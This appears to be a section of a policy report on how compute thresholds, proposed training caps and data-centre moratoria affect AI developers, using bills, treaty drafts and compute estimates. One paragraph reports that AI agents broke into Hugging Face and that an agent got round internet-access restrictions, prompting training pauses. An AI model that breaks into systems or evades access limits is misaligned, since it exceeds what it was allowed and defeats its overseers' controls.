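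How much compute China loses depends heavily on these choices. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops delays the growth of China's large clusters by a little over a month by the end of 2028. If that relationship is linear, stopping 90 per cent instead of 30 per cent would add more than six months of delay. The model counts chips and does not directly predict how good Chinese AI models will be.

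Doubt about enforcement has so far affected each group differently. Banks, server makers and American cloud companies quickly stopped or narrowed their business with Chinese customers, because they could lose far more than another contract would earn them. Chinese companies have more reason to wait, since leaving a Johor data centre early would mean giving up computing power that BIS might let them keep. Existing leases and chips stay in place, but new data centres aren't getting funded. If this continues, renting would stop growing before it started to shrink, even if BIS never rejected an application.

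BIS can amend the rule at any time, and companies have until 19 January to ask it to change the threshold or the 90-day clause. It doesn't have to answer them before the operators' deadline 29 days later. Landlords and lenders that hope for a revision therefore have reason to wait, the landlords by keeping their Chinese tenants until February and the lenders by delaying their decisions.

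## Training records: thresholds and proposed caps on training compute

By early December 2026, no government appeared to have announced a limit on the size of training runs with a start date. There were only bills, treaty drafts and public appeals. This makes it much harder to say how such a limit would affect what developers train than how chip limits affect what they buy. The closest evidence comes from training compute thresholds, which allow large runs but attach duties to them.

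### Bills and treaty drafts

The US proposal closest to a cap is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders announced on 3 September 2026 and published with Representative Greg Casar on 23 September. It would pause work on every AI system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, according to Heffernan's *Democrats' AI curbs are the dumbest idea in Washington* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Developers have no start date to plan around, because the pause would depend on when Congress passed the bill.

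Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari said the next day that a pause on advanced AI should top the new agenda. Both versions of the bill were still in committee, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and they lapse if they have not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. President Trump opposes such limits. A developer could therefore reasonably have estimated that q, the chance of enforcement, was higher in November than in September but still very low.

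*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight international proposals. Four would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup>, 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, depending on the proposal, and the other four give no figure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the strictest. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction. It would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval above 10<sup>22</sup>, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside a monitored site. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

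Developers' belief in a cap would depend partly on whether inspectors could find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, such a site would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a month. A site with a tenth as many chips, which satellites might miss, would take about ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could track new chips from the factory, so the difficulty is undeclared chips that owners already hold. Anyone who expected such a treaty and meant to evade it would have reason to buy chips before tracking began, as in the stockpiling example.

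### Thresholds that trigger duties

Several governments have written compute thresholds into law or come close to it.

| Measure | Threshold | Dates | What developers above it had to do, or would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Signed 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government |
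| California's SB 1047 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a cost above $100 million | Passed August 2024; vetoed 29 September 2024 | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | In force 1 August 2024; duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents |
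| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Signed December 2025; effective 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |

In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule under the American order that would have required developers to report every quarter on any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations that they planned for the next six months. BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill would use the same threshold to decide which systems must go through government testing before release.

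LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that fixed thresholds go out of date as developers learn to get more from the same computation. Developers can also plan their training runs to stay below a fixed threshold.

### How to test for avoidance

Economists test whether people or firms avoid a threshold by counting how many fall just below it. For example, British businesses must charge value-added tax once their yearly turnover passes £90,000, and unusually many report a turnover slightly under that. In this method, called a bunching test, researchers use the pattern further from the threshold to estimate how many cases they would expect on each side, then compare that with the actual count.

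Suppose that developers have trained about 90 models near a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and that we sort these models into bands, each covering twice as much compute as the one before. All the numbers are invented.

| Training compute (10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) | 1.25–2.5 | 2.5–5 | 5–10 | 10–20 | 20–40 | 40–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models if there were no threshold | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
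| Models with a threshold at 10 | 20 | 18 | 25 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| The same models as outsiders estimate them | 20 | 21 | 16 | 14 | 9 | 10 |

In the second row, the band just below the threshold has nine more models than expected and the band just above it has nine fewer. So nine of the 14 developers that would have slightly exceeded the threshold chose a smaller run instead.

The third row assumes that developers don't publish their training compute and that outside estimates are equally likely to be half the true figure, correct, or double it. A third of the models in each band then move down one band and a third move up. The two bands beside the threshold hold 16 and 14 models, the same as if no developer had avoided the threshold. The only remaining signs of avoidance are small bumps further from the threshold, which look like chance.

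### What the public estimates show

Epoch, which publishes the most widely used estimates of training compute, had by June 2025 identified more than 30 models from 12 developers that it believed were trained with over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and during 2024 developers announced about two more a month. EU negotiators had agreed on the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in December 2023, so most of these developers first exceeded it after they knew what it would be.

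Meta disclosed that it had trained Llama 3.1 405B, released nine days before the AI Act entered into force, with 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, almost four times the Act's threshold. The duties would have cost Meta little compared with what it spent on AI, and such a large overshoot suggests that avoiding them was not a priority.

Some well-known models are below the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. But a developer trying to use as much compute as possible without crossing the threshold would stop at 8 or 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or at about 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> if it left a margin for the 30 per cent error the Commission accepts in estimates. DeepSeek had few chips, and OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B to run on a single GPU, so both had reasons other than the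 AI Act to train a modest model.

The estimates can't rule out a smaller amount of bunching. Most leading American developers stopped publishing training compute after GPT-4, so Epoch estimates it from reports about chips and training time or, for some models, from test scores. A method based on test scores will overestimate the compute of an unusually efficient model, such as a strong model trained just under a threshold. The missing figures are probably not missing at random, because a company slightly over a threshold has more reason to withhold its figure than one far below it.

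There are even fewer cases for the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. The first models that Epoch put above it were probably xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both released in February 2025, within six weeks of Trump revoking the executive order. Holding back the releases would not have spared the companies from reporting, because the order covered training itself, and they had done much of that training in 2024. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, publicly supported SB 1047 in August 2024, weeks after his company had started up a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in Memphis. At 40 per cent of peak speed, such a cluster reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a month.

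Epoch estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a drop that a bunching test might flag. It was the first time a major new GPT model had used less than the one before. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in what developers got for their money. Until late 2024, they used nearly all their training compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. They then found that they could improve a model more cheaply with post-training, in which it practises tasks and receives feedback. OpenAI could get a better model quickly by doing a lot of post-training on a smaller base model. Doing the same with a base the size of GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more practice tasks, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release a model soon. Epoch expected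 GPT-6 to use more compute again.

Fear of regulation is a weak alternative explanation for the cut in compute. When GPT-5 came out, no American rule with a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold was in force. SB 1047 had been vetoed, the governor of New York had not yet signed the RAISE Act, and the Commerce Department had said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for the weights of models above that threshold. The EU threshold was ten times lower, too low for the cut to have brought GPT-5 under it.

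This evidence concerns thresholds, which subject developers to some paperwork, testing and legal risk, whereas a cap would prohibit larger training runs. The lack of obvious bunching at 10<sup>25</sup> suggests that the duties are a small burden compared with the gain from a larger run, but it is not evidence that developers would ignore a cap.

### Europe before the fines

The EU AI Act gave developers twenty months between the agreement on the threshold and the first duties, and another year before the Commission could fine them. Models already on the European market by 2 August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply.

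A developer that valued those two years should have hurried to release its next model in July 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B on 5 August and GPT-5 on 7 August, missing the exemption by less than a week. Either it did not value the exemption much or it could not finish in time. The first explanation seems more likely for a company that releases several models a year, since its newer models would have to comply anyway.

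Companies responded more visibly by signing or refusing to sign a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. The Commission told developers that signing would be a simple way to show that they complied. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

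Neither choice was much of a burden at the time. Meta faced no fines for a year. The Commission promised to be lenient during that year with signatories that had not yet put everything in place, and several of them had already published safety policies that overlapped with much of the code. Mistral joined more than 40 other European companies that July in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the Act, then signed the code weeks later, after the Commission had refused. Mistral appears to have lobbied to lower q, failed, and then chosen the easiest way to comply.

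Some companies also held products back from Europe, though the compute threshold doesn't explain the best-known cases. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. At the time it was in a dispute with privacy regulators over training on Europeans' posts. It did release the text-only Llama 3.1 405B there, the one model clearly above the threshold. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU in February 2025, eleven weeks after its American launch, but it launched the same day in Britain, where the AI Act doesn't apply.

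### Calls to slow down

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not. The sponsors of a later bill on data centres quote the letter in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). No leading developer announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as a correction to the letter. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched xAI in July 2023.

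On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay urging a slower pace. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and Trump dismissed the idea two days later. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators may find reasons to stop a training run, but neither promise limits how large a run can be.

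OpenAI did stop some training that year. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In late September it paused tool-using work on its most capable models because an agent got round restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. The August pause came before both Amodei's essay and the Sanders bill. The September pause came after both, but an incident five days earlier could explain it. These pauses are better evidence that a developer will stop when its own systems misbehave than that it will stop because it expects a law.

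They also complicate a claim by the bill's sponsors. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office recalled on 3 September that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt development if their systems outgrew their safeguards, and said that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. A two-week pause was a step, though it may not count as a meaningful one. But Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause unless it held a significant lead over its competitors.

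Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill. The release can't have been a reaction to the bill, because a launch of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare. Timing alone therefore doesn't show that a developer was responding to a proposal.

Spending did not slow either. Nvidia kept increasing its supply commitments through October, after Amodei's essay and the bill had both been published. That would have been a large risk if its biggest customers had planned to train less. However, most chips also serve users or run experiments, so developers could slow their largest training runs for a while without cancelling orders.

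### Pauses on building

A government can also cap compute by limiting data centres, and US officials have gone further with this than with limits on training. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders introduced in March 2026, would freeze construction and upgrades at sites including data centres above 20 megawatts that are designed for dense server racks or liquid cooling. Twenty megawatts can power about 14,000 H100s and their cooling. Like the superintelligence bill, the act has not passed.

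More than 300 local governments have adopted pauses on data centers. SemiAnalysis checked them against its records of individual projects and found that they would probably delay only three, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027, a forecast that had barely changed in a year. A pause usually stops officials from accepting new applications but leaves existing permits alone, so it doesn't affect the sites that will open soonest.

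Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on data centre permits, but officials did not apply it consistently. Baddour's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (2026) reports that two campaign groups identified 35 permitting actions by state regulators in the following weeks. Builders who carried on as before had judged the order correctly, at least until then. Bousquin's *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (2026) found in late October that the largest technology companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar sites despite state restrictions.

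Investors were more nervous. On 5 November, two days after the elections, the Nasdaq fell 5.5 per cent and Nvidia fell 9 per cent. *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026) linked the falls to fear of tougher scrutiny of AI and data centres. UBS analysts estimated that pauses could put about 30 per cent of the capacity due in 2028 at risk (Nishant and Valetkevitch, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*). This estimate is consistent with SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2027, because sites due in 2028 are more likely to need permits they don't yet have.

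The election was not the only cause, since higher interest rates had already made lenders wary of smaller cloud companies. Shares in two such companies, CoreWeave and Nebius, had lost at least half their value since 6 October, presumably mostly before anyone had voted. Still, the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record that day. As with the Malaysian loan for Nvidia chips, nervous lenders can stop a project even if no limit is ever enforced.

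### Would an announced cap set off a rush?

Critics of a cap with a published start date argue that it would bring forward the training it is meant to prevent. Suppose a government announces a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that will begin in six months and exempts existing models. A developer with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could use about six times that much compute to train a single model before the cap began. It would have reason to do so even if it had planned a smaller model, because the larger one would keep its advantage for as long as the cap lasted. It might also cut short the safety tests that normally interrupt a run.

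Some treaty drafts would give developers a reason to train large models before the limits take effect. Scher and colleagues would ban new training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but let people keep using existing AI systems. They propose phasing the agreement in, so developers would know at each stage that the next was coming. They also estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A developer that expected such a pause would want the largest possible lead before it began.

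Developers are short of chips, and announcing a cap can't create more of them in six months, but developers can still speed up a training run by moving chips from other uses. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than for the final training of the models it released. A company facing a deadline could suspend its experiments for a few months, but its largest run would then rely on less-tested methods. GPT-5 is also some evidence that the biggest possible run isn't always the best use of the chips. If a developer lacks the practice tasks to post-train a huge base model well, it gains less from rushing the pre-training than the FLOP count implies.

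A government could also remove most of the incentive to rush by exempting only models that a developer had finished training by the day the cap was announced. Tax laws sometimes apply from the day a minister announces them, to stop people from rearranging their affairs before the vote. Anything trained after the announcement would be unusable once the cap began, so a developer that believed this would have no reason to rush. A developer that put q at 5 per cent might train the model anyway, since it would expect to keep it. The Sanders bill, as Heffernan describes it, covers every system above 10<sup>25</sup> regardless of when the developer trained it, so finishing early would bring no obvious protection.

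The European case is the only one so far to combine large developers subject to the rules, a known date and an exemption for existing models, and it produced no visible rush to finish models early. But a cap would give developers a stronger reason to rush, because finishing early would leave them with a model that competitors could not legally match, whereas in Europe it only spared them paperwork.
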